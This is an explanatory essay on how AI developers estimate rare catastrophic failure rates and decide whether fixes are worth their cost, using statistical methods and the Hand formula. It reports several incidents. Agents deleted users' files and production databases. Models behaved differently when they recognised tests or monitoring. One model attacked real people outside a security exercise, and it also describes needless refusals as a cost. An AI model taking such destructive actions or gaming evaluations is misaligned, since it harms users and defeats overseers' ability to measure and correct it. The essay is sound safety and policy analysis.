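# How AI developers should decide whether to fix rare catastrophic failures

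## What counts as a rare catastrophic failure, and what can a developer do about it?

A rare catastrophic failure is a failure of an AI system that is very unlikely in any single use but does very severe harm when it happens. AI developers, the companies that train AI models and release them to the public, often learn of such failures through testing before release or complaints soon after. They must decide whether to fix the fault, limit it, disclose it or accept it. Car makers have faced the same decision for decades, and much of the relevant law developed around them.

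In July 2026, Matt Shumer, who heads the start-up OthersideAI, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost every file on his Mac. GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's programming model that can run commands on a user's computer. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a helper process running the model got the location of the user's home folder wrong and then ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it.

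OpenAI had some idea that this could happen. Two weeks before the launch, it published a system card, a document describing a developer's tests of a model and their results. 李 (2026) reported in *大模型安全拉响警报*, for the Chinese technology site IT168, that OpenAI warned in the card that the model tended to treat any action as permitted unless someone had plainly forbidden it. When one user asked it to delete three virtual machines (rented computers in the cloud) numbered 1, 2 and 3, it could not find them and deleted 5, 6 and 7 instead. OpenAI expected destructive actions to be rare and released the model. 李 reasonably cautions that a handful of complaints cannot show how common the deletions were, or that the model alone was to blame.

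### Chance, number of uses and severity

Engineers call a particular way of going wrong a failure mode. Here it is an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) deleting data that nobody asked it to delete. Three quantities describe a failure mode: its chance per use, the number of uses, and its severity, meaning how much harm one occurrence does. Together they give the expected harm:

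expected harm = chance per use × number of uses × average severity

Leaving out severity, the failure rate times the number of uses gives the expected number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this number to turn test results into a forecast of incidents. If a fault occurs once in ten million uses, someone who used the system a hundred times a day would wait about 270 years, on average, to encounter it. At a billion uses a day, the developer should expect it 100 times a day.

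*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one such output a day on average. If the failures are independent, about 37% of days pass without one, whereas with an average of 100 a day, essentially no days do.

A billion uses a day is a realistic figure. ChatGPT users sent over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when it had about 700 million weekly users, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at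 the start. So a fault can become more frequent while the model stays the same, and if use doubles while a developer halves the chance of failure per use, the number of failures doesn't change.

The count should exclude uses that could not cause the failure, such as a question about a recipe when the failure is deleting files. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6's file deletions usually required three conditions at once, including that the user had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the machine. The failure would look vanishingly rare as a share of all ChatGPT messages, but a good deal more common as a share of full-access sessions. Both rates could be correct, so a stated rate means little until the developer says what counts as a use.

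The chance of failure per use also varies with the request. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Any single figure is therefore an average over some mix of users and requests, and it is hard to estimate.

The severity of a failure depends heavily on things outside the model, such as where backups are kept. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes three cases in which agents deleted production databases, the live databases that businesses run on. On the coding platform Replit, an agent deleted one during a declared freeze on changes, and the platform's rollback restored the data. At DataTalks.Club, the agent also destroyed the automatic backups, and the owner waited a day for a copy that Amazon's support staff happened to hold. At PocketOS, the hosting provider,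 Railway, recovered the data from its own backups. In all three cases, the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and the data survived because the agent could not reach every copy.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 reports of agents harming files or exposing them to harm. In 40% of the reports where the outcome was known, nobody could fully recover the data. The share among all such accidents is probably lower, because people who quickly restore their files have little reason to report anything.

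### Many small harms and one large one

Two failure modes can have the same expected harm but call for quite different handling. For example, 100 deletions a day at $1,000 each cost $100,000 a day. A failure that would cost $1 billion and has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening on any given day has the same expected daily harm.

If the deletions are independent of one another, the daily count will stay between about 80 and 120 on 95% of days. The developer can study them, compensate the victims and see within a week whether a fix has worked. The billion-dollar failure takes 27 years to happen on average, and until then the developer has no cases to study. Five years without one is very little evidence about whether the danger is real.

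California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The law also makes developers report some smaller incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. The deletions in the example would add up to $1 billion after 27 years and still fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The ordinary sense of "catastrophic" is wider and includes the loss of a person's business in one of those hundred daily accidents.

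Failures that look separate can also be linked, because so many people rely on the same few models. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compares 34 models on a set of clinical questions. The dangerous errors clustered in a few questions. All 34 models got one question wrong, and 33 gave answers that the researchers classed as high-risk. A doctor who checked one model's answer against another's would have gained false confidence, and every hospital that asked the same question would have met the same error.

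Insurers worry more about many claims arriving at once than about any single large one. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, traces the danger to dependence on a few model providers and presents a severe scenario with around $100 billion in direct losses. Rosanes points out in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the company behind the study sells insurance for AI agents and gains from alarm about them. The point about shared models holds regardless of the dollar figure.

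### The developer's choices

A developer that knows of a failure mode has six broad choices, and each works on a different part of the sum.

| Choice | For an agent that deletes files | What it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Train it to stop and ask before deleting | Chance per use |
| Add a filter or monitor | Have separate software block deletions or hold them for approval | Chance per use |
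| Restrict users or features | Withhold full access to the computer, or offer it only to vetted customers | Number of risky uses, and severity |
| Warn | Tell users to keep backups and limit access | The same, if users act on it |
| Withdraw the model | Take it off the market | Number of uses |
| Accept the risk | Release or keep the model as it is | Nothing |

Part of this list comes from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy paper that draws on how cybersecurity teams respond to attacks. It sorts the measures a developer can take after release into limits on users, frequency of use, capabilities or features, and permitted uses, along with shutdown. The paper addresses much larger disasters than lost files, on the order of several million deaths, which may be why it doesn't include accepting the risk as an option.

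They also separate containment, which stops the harm from spreading, from remediation, which deals with the cause. The distinction is useful because containment can be much faster. A developer can switch off a feature in an afternoon, then spend two months retraining the model.

Every option has drawbacks, and some are weaker than they sound. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* notes that a rule can require a user to approve an exact command before each deletion without showing which files the command will delete. The user could then approve the very mistake that wipes the disk. Restricting access addresses the cause more directly, since *What Breaks When LLMs Code* (2026) finds that the risk of catastrophic failure rises with an agent's freedom to change its surroundings. But that freedom is also what makes the agent worth paying for. OpenAI's system card served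 as a warning, but probably few people read a system card before installing a coding tool.

Withdrawing a model is easiest soon after release. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model once customers had built services on it. A shutdown then breaks those services, which puts lives at risk in some industries, and sends customers to competitors who may be less careful.

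Retraining and filters lower the chance of a failure but don't bring it to zero. The risk that remains after the safeguards are in place is called residual risk, and any developer that releases a model accepts some of it.

### How fixing a model differs from replacing a car part

A car maker that finds a weak bolt can design a stronger one, test it, and be fairly sure that the headlights still work. A model's behaviour, by contrast, comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which training sets all together, so engineers can't simply replace the ones responsible for deleting files. The usual remedy is more training, which changes the model's behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people's ratings of answers guide the training, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the capability behind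 them. The old behaviour may come back under an unusual request.

A repair can also create new faults, so the developer has to test far more than the behaviour it meant to change. The most common side effect is probably needless refusal. For example, an agent that has learned to be wary of deletion may refuse to clear a folder of temporary files. At a billion uses a day, a fix that caused one needless refusal in every 10,000 uses would produce 100,000 refusals a day to prevent 100 deletions. The fix might well still be worthwhile, but the developer has to weigh the refusals against the deletions.

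Sometimes the best fix is outside the model. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues 487 events, treats agent failures as failures of whole systems, in which a model's behaviour combines with passwords, tools and the authority someone has given it. After the PocketOS deletion, the hosting provider, Railway, changed its software so that deletions take effect only after a delay. This protects Railway's customers from deletions by any agent, no matter who trained it.

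AI developers can deliver a fix much more easily than car makers, who often need owners to bring their cars to a garage. Most large commercial models are hosted, meaning that they run on computers the developer controls, so any change, including a bad fix, reaches every user at once.

A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 2, cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a correction. O'Brien and colleagues left such models out of their scheme because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable", and stolen weights raise the same difficulty. After release, the developer can still issue a warning or publish a better version, but it loses most of its other options.

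### The legal terms

People who suffer harm can sue the developer under tort law, which governs compensation for injuries. Most such claims rest on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that the standard is what a reasonably prudent developer would have done, so a developer is not excused by ignorance of a common safety technique, or by following industry custom if the whole industry is lax. A claim also requires that somebody was injured, so risky conduct alone is not enough. One well-known test of reasonable care, the Hand formula, compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent.

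Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas as traditional examples, and says that courts are reluctant to add others. Special rules for defective products mix strict liability with negligence, but it is unclear whether they cover AI. Choi doubts that a system counts as a "product" when teams of people continually manage it behind the scenes. That continual management is also what makes a hosted model easy to update. For cars, the law can also require a recall.

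A developer that loses in court pays compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss. If its conduct was outrageous, it may also owe punitive damages, which are meant to punish it and deter others. Evidence of what the company knew often comes out through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. These would include any risk record, meaning an internal document that states a known risk, its estimated size, or the reasons for fixing or accepting it. Jurors could see a spreadsheet with a prediction of 100 deletions a day, and a note approving the release, just after hearing from someone affected by one of those deletions.

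## How can a developer estimate how often a rare failure will happen?

The simplest method is to test the model many times and count the failures. For a rare failure the count is usually zero, which doesn't mean the rate is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a formula for this situation in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After n operations without a particular complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n, provided n is above 30.

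If the true failure rate is p, the chance that N independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. That chance is 5% when pN is about 3. So if the true rate were above 3/N, the tester would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
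| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A hundred thousand tests without a failure can't rule out 30,000 failures a day, though the true rate may be far lower or even zero. To show with 95% confidence that an agent wrongly deletes files no more than 100 times a day, a developer would need 30 million clean tests, each with a simulated computer and a way to check what happened to the files. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test.

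### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A pass-or-fail test doesn't show how close a model came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a safe answer 999 times and a dangerous one the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a given request produces the failure the request's elicitation probability. A developer can measure it by repeating the request many times and counting the failures, or by checking the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

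One method uses the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test set to estimate how fast the maximum rises as the set grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the highest values fall along a straight line on a suitable scale. The method extends that line to a much larger number of requests. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold.

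A developer may be able to estimate how often a failure will happen before seeing it once. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 produces the failure once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest request in 10,000 will fail about once in 460 tries, the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60, and the riskiest in a million about once in 15.

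To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts of how many requests would exceed a set danger level were off by a factor of only six or seven.

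Those comparisons covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion daily uses is a millionfold increase. The researchers expect the trend to continue, but checking it would take the billions of queries that the method is meant to avoid.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the forecast can go wrong if the line bends beyond the test data or if the test set lacks the kind of request that causes the worst failures. If that kind makes up one request in 100,000, a test set of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the line will describe only the safer requests. They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they picked for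 its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

Jones and colleagues had found the opposite tendency, as their forecasts of the highest probability were too low only 34% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the way the method fits its line usually pushes forecasts up, so something about the real prompts must have outweighed this effect. My guess is their variety, since one model given one instruction probably writes requests that are more alike than those of thousands of users.

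Another proposal is to train the model so that its riskiest scores follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, it typically cut the error by a factor closer to three.

### Making failures common enough to count

Another approach is importance sampling, in which the developer makes the failure more common and then corrects the estimate to account for that. Suppose an altered model gives a harmful answer in 50 of 500 tries, and it was 1,000 times more likely than the original model to give each of those answers. Each one then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the 50 together count as 0.05 failures, and the estimated rate for the original model is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. Measuring that rate by direct testing would have taken tens of thousands of tries.

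Angell and colleagues built their altered models by adjusting a model's internal activity so that it refused less often. They tested five models on 313 harmful requests, used an automated judge to classify the answers, and compared their estimates with those from 10,000 ordinary answers per request. Importance sampling matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely reply, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries.

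The correction works only if the altered model can fail in all the ways that the original can. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the alteration should ideally make every route to the failure more likely by a similar factor. Otherwise a few samples with very large weights can dominate the estimate. For instance, a developer that made its agent careless about folder names might learn little about deletions caused by the agent misreading an instruction.

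Angell and colleagues estimated the risk for one fixed request at a time. It is harder to estimate the rate across all the inputs a model may receive. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem, which they call low probability estimation, on very small models where they could measure the true rates by brute force. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model and counted how often particular tokens (words or pieces of words) were its top choice. They then chose tokens with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

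Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate how often a model will output a chosen token. Their importance sampling searched for inputs that would trigger the token, while activation extrapolation needs no such input. One version of activation extrapolation records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns about 65,000 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the result is reliable only if the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling did better overall, and both methods beat direct sampling.

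When Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such zeros with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer wouldn't know in practice. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

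Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into stages and multiplies their probabilities. Five stages with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in 100,000. The method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token and included some large underestimates. They suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates. I think that's right for a first look, since a developer would respond to a false alarm by testing more but might release the model after a false zero. But an exaggerated rate can also draw money away from fixing a more dangerous fault.

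All of these experiments tested something much simpler than an agent that works for hours on someone's computer. The low-probability studies used models with at most four layers, and the others mostly scored single replies. The methods can help a developer tell whether a failure rate is closer to one in a million or one in a billion, but I would not yet trust their estimates for file deletions without evidence from real use.

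### Counting failures after release

Release provides evidence of how often a rare failure happens, because millions of people use the model in ways that no tester thought of. To estimate the rate, the developer needs both the number of failures and the number of uses that could have caused one. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that a developer may be unable to recover either number if it didn't collect it from the start.

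User complaints undercount failures because some people don't notice them, don't blame the model or don't bother to report them. If 12 people report a wrongful deletion in a month with 60 million full-access sessions, the apparent rate is one in five million sessions. If only one victim in 20 complains, the real rate is one in 250,000. Newspaper coverage can also change the share of victims who complain from one week to the next, even when the model hasn't changed.

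Automated monitoring avoids some of this, but a count based on logs will miss failures that leave no trace in them. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an article for the research organisation METR, notes that recent incidents were easier to notice because the models left so much evidence in their logs and written reasoning.

Comparing two separate counts of a failure can help a developer estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose a monitor flags 80 wrongful deletions in a month, users report 30, and 20 are on both lists. The monitor caught two thirds of the deletions that users reported. If it also caught two thirds of all wrongful deletions, there were about 120, so about 30 were on neither list. This estimate will be too low if dramatic deletions are easier for the monitor to flag and users are also more likely to report them.

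Monitoring can also give warning before the first failure. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real requests and using it to forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. An advantage of this method is that it uses the requests people actually send.

### Why the rate in tests can be wrong

The rule of three accounts for bad luck in the sample, but not for differences between the tests and real use, which nearly always exist. For example, a tester who never gave GPT-5.6 full access to a computer could have run a million tests without seeing a failure and learned almost nothing about its file deletions.

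Attackers make the difference larger because they look for the requests that work. *SCARCE* (2026) deals with this by treating the users as a large ordinary group and a small hostile one, whose share the developer can vary:

overall rate = (1 − hostile share) × ordinary rate + hostile share × attackers' rate

If a system fails once in every 10 million ordinary uses, a billion uses a day will produce about 100 failures. If one use in 10,000 is an attack and 1% of attacks succeed, attacks will cause another 1,000 failures a day. Attackers can also send the same request repeatedly. If a request works once in 10,000 tries on average, an attacker who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

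Failures also cluster on particular inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and Tiwari (2026) found that a small subset of inputs caused most of the failures in the tasks they studied. By concentrating their tests on the inputs most likely to fail, they found large differences in failure rate between models with nearly identical benchmark scores. Clustering can make results from an ordinary test set look far more reassuring than they are. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 prompts 100 times each, for 100,000 tests without a failure. If the failure depends mainly on the prompt, this is closer to 1,000 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is nearer to 3 in 1,000 than to 3 in 100,000.

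Finally, a model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discussed this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

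A small experiment suggests how large the error could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but understating a failure rate fivefold would be a serious error.

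Developers publish more about how often models suspect they are being tested than about how that suspicion changes their behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found signs that test awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

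In July 2026, during an AISI hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the test. A model that thinks nobody real can get hurt may behave worse in a test than it would elsewhere. But the researchers advise against dismissing bad behaviour for this reason, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed.

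### Stating the rate as a range

A single number doesn't show these problems, so a developer should give a range and state what it covers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs in the July exercise. That is 21%, with a 95% range of about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. The range applies to that exercise, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off, so it is of very little use for estimating how often Mythos 5 would take such actions in an ordinary office.

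The developer also has to define what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* shows that broader definitions, which include outputs such as gibberish, change both the forecast number of incidents and how models compare. For file deletions, the developer must decide whether to count a file that was restored from the recycle bin.

Suppose a developer runs 10 million independent tests of an agent with full access and finds two wrongful deletions. The best single estimate of the failure rate is two in 10 million, and the standard 95% range for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2. At 20 million full-access sessions a day, the developer should expect about four deletions a day, with a range from one every two days to 14 a day.

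That range accounts only for sampling error. If the model might have failed a fifth as often as usual because it recognised the tests, the upper end rises to about 70 a day. The factor of five is a judgement based on little evidence, so the developer should state it separately, explain the reason for it, and replace it when a better measurement is available. A useful entry would read: "About 4 wrongful deletions a day in 20 million full-access sessions; 0.5 to 14 allowing for sampling error; up to 70 if the model recognised our tests."

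If a fix is worth making even at the low end of the range, the developer can make it without narrowing the range. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to release the model and wait for better data. At four deletions a day, a week of complete monitoring would narrow the range to about 2.7–5.8 a day, but 28 people would lose files that week.

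## When is a fix worth its cost?

Once a developer has estimated how often a failure will happen, it can use the Hand formula to weigh the cost of a fix against the harm prevented. Judge Learned Hand set out the formula in a 1947 case about a sunken barge.

### The barge and the formula

On 4 January 1944, a tug went to pull a barge out of a crowded row in New York Harbor. Two men from the tug first checked the ropes that held a neighbouring row of six barges to its pier, but did it badly. The six broke loose and drifted until one of them, the Anna C, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, the man employed to look after the barge, had left 21 hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence. The Anna C sank with its cargo of flour.

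Her owner, Conners Marine, wanted compensation from the companies responsible for the tug. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals court had to decide whether Conners was partly at fault for leaving her unattended. Earlier cases pointed both ways. Hand explained that no general rule was possible, because the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

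B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula in this case, its most famous application. He observed that the danger rises in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that, in a harbour busy with wartime traffic, Conners should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. It therefore reduced Conners's compensation for the sinking by a third.

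For an AI system with many users, P becomes the expected number of failures over a given period and L their average severity, so P × L is the expected harm. The burden has to be measured over the same period.

### Comparing one fix at a time

Hand was considering a yes-or-no choice, whether to have a man on the barge. A developer can usually spend a little more or less, and few fixes remove a fault completely. Economists therefore use a marginal version of the formula, which compares the cost of each further precaution with the expected harm it prevents. Feldman and Kim (2002), in *The Hand Rule And United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, point out that this differs from the test Hand applied. If C is the amount spent on precautions and H(C) is the expected harm that remains, the best level of spending minimizes C + H(C). The developer should keep spending as long as another dollar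 removes more than a dollar of expected harm.

Suppose a fault is expected to cause $10 million of harm during the year a model stays in service. A filter would cost $4 million and remove 80% of the harm. Retraining the model as well would cost another $6 million and remove the rest.

| Step | Further cost | Further harm prevented | The same, if failures are five times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
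| Fix A | $4 million | $8 million | $40 million |
| Fix B, after A | $6 million | $2 million | $10 million |

Only Fix A is worth its cost. A developer that considered the two fixes as a package would miss this, because together they cost $10 million and prevent $10 million of harm. Stopping after Fix A leaves a net gain of $4 million. If the true failure rate is five times the estimate, Fix B is worth its cost too.

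The developer doesn't need to know the exact rate. Fix A is worth its cost if the true rate is more than half the estimate, and Fix B is worth its cost if the true rate is more than three times the estimate. If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the rate is five times the estimate, and that otherwise the estimate is right, the expected harm is $22 million. Fix B would prevent $4.4 million of that, which is less than its $6 million cost. It would be worthwhile if that chance were above 50%.

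The same numbers limit how much the developer should spend on further testing. A test that settled the question would have a 30% chance of leading the developer to make Fix B, which would then bring a net gain of $4 million. The test is therefore worth up to 30% of $4 million, or $1.2 million, less any harm done while the developer waits for the result.

Whether a fix is worth its cost also depends on how long it lasts. If the developer can reuse the new training in later models that would otherwise have the same fault, Fix B prevents another $2 million of harm each year and recovers its cost in three years, even at the original failure rate.

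Fixes often overlap, which makes a second fix worth less than the first. If a filter and retraining would each stop 80% of deletions on their own, and their misses are independent, whichever is added second stops 80% of the remaining 20%. With $10 million of expected harm, the first fix is worth $8 million and the second $1.6 million.

Users' own precautions overlap with the developer's in the same way. In an example from Feldman and Kim, an accident has a one-in-ten chance of causing a $1,000 loss, so the expected loss is $100. The injurer can prevent it entirely for $60, and the victim can halve the chance for $40. The injurer's spending $60 reduces the expected loss by $100 if the victim does nothing, but by only $50 if the victim has already spent $40.

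Under the standard economic model, a developer that could have prevented the deletions more cheaply than its users can't use their backups as an excuse for skipping the fix. The model judges each party on the assumption that the other behaves as it would in the cheapest arrangement. In the example, that arrangement is for the injurer to spend $60 and the victim nothing. If only the victim acts, precautions and expected losses total $90. An injurer that doesn't spend the $60 is therefore negligent, even when the victim has been careful.

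### Putting a price on a death

The burden and the harm must be in the same unit for the formula to work, usually dollars. This is awkward when a failure could kill someone, such as when a medical chatbot gives bad advice. Economists convert deaths to dollars using the value of a statistical life, the total amount people together pay to prevent one expected death.

In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) explains the value of a statistical life with an example about wages. Suppose 10,000 workers each receive an extra $910 a year for a job with a one-in-10,000 annual risk of death. One of them is expected to die each year, and together they receive $9.1 million for accepting that risk, which is the value of a statistical life in this example. Researchers estimate the extra pay by comparing wages in safer and more dangerous jobs, after allowing for other differences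 between the jobs and the workers. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not what they would accept for certain death.

The $9.1 million was the official figure for American transport policy, with 2012 as the base year. The current figure is $14.2 million, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026. The increase reflects higher prices and real incomes. At $14.2 million, each of the 10,000 workers would receive $1,420.

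The number can also show that a precaution costs too much. Viscusi uses Justice Stephen Breyer's example of a regulation that costs $100 billion and saves ten lives a year for 40 years. That is $250 million per life, almost 18 times the department's current figure. Breyer calculated that spending at this rate would be like every car buyer paying an extra $48,077 for a slightly safer car.

Court awards for a death are far lower than the value of a statistical life, which Viscusi puts at about ten times a worker's lost earnings. The awards are mainly a form of insurance for the family, and the victim's lost income usually makes up a large part of them. Courts also set them after the death, when it is too late to ask what the victim would have paid to avoid the risk. The developer has to decide earlier, when many people each face a small chance of dying.

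Suppose a fault in a medical chatbot gives each of 10,000 patients a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, and a fix costs $5 million. A developer that expected to pay $1.4 million to the family of a patient who died would leave the fault alone. But the fix costs $500 per patient, which is less than the $1,420 each patient would pay to remove the risk at the department's figure. Car makers once used court awards to value deaths in their own safety studies, and Viscusi says jurors found the sums offensively low.

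The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration made a similar mistake in 1982 when it assessed a proposed rule on warning workers about dangerous chemicals. It valued each death the rule would prevent at the victim's lost earnings and medical bills. By that measure the costs exceeded the benefits, and White House budget officials rejected the rule. A new analysis used a value of a statistical life of $3 million, about ten times as much per death. The benefits then exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

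Viscusi suggests that even the value of a statistical life may be too low for deaths caused by a defect, and would treat it as a minimum. The estimates are based on the extra pay workers receive for taking a risk, whereas a patient who trusts a faulty chatbot gets nothing for the risk.

The same method works for smaller losses. If 10,000 users would each pay 50 cents to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of losing all their files, preventing one such loss is worth $5,000, which could be much more than a court would award for lost family photographs.

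### What belongs in the burden

The most visible cost of fixing a model is the computing power and staff time needed to retrain and retest it. Monitors and filters also cost money every time they run. A monitor that costs a tenth of a cent per session would cost $7.3 million a year at 20 million sessions a day.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that the law should expect developers to correct AI faults quickly because they can do so with software updates. This argument is most convincing when the fix is a change in permissions or a simple filter. The cost of a fix that requires retraining is harder to estimate, because the developer may not know in advance whether retraining will work.

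When a fix holds up a release, users have to wait for the new model's benefits. Only the delay added by the fix should count against it. If the launch has to wait a month for new data centres anyway, a fix that takes three weeks may add no delay. The developer may also lose sales to a competitor. Those sales matter to its shareholders, but customers who get a similar model elsewhere lose little, so a calculation of the total loss to everyone should include only the difference in value between the two models. Delay can also cause harm if it keeps people on an older model that fails more often.

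Lost usefulness is often the largest cost of a fix and the hardest to measure. The fix in the earlier example prevents 100 deletions a day, which would cost $1,000 each, but causes 100,000 needless refusals. It breaks even if each refusal costs a user $1, which is about two minutes for someone whose time is worth $30 an hour. The fix is worthwhile if most users rephrase the request and carry on, but probably not if the refusals interrupt long jobs that people left running overnight.

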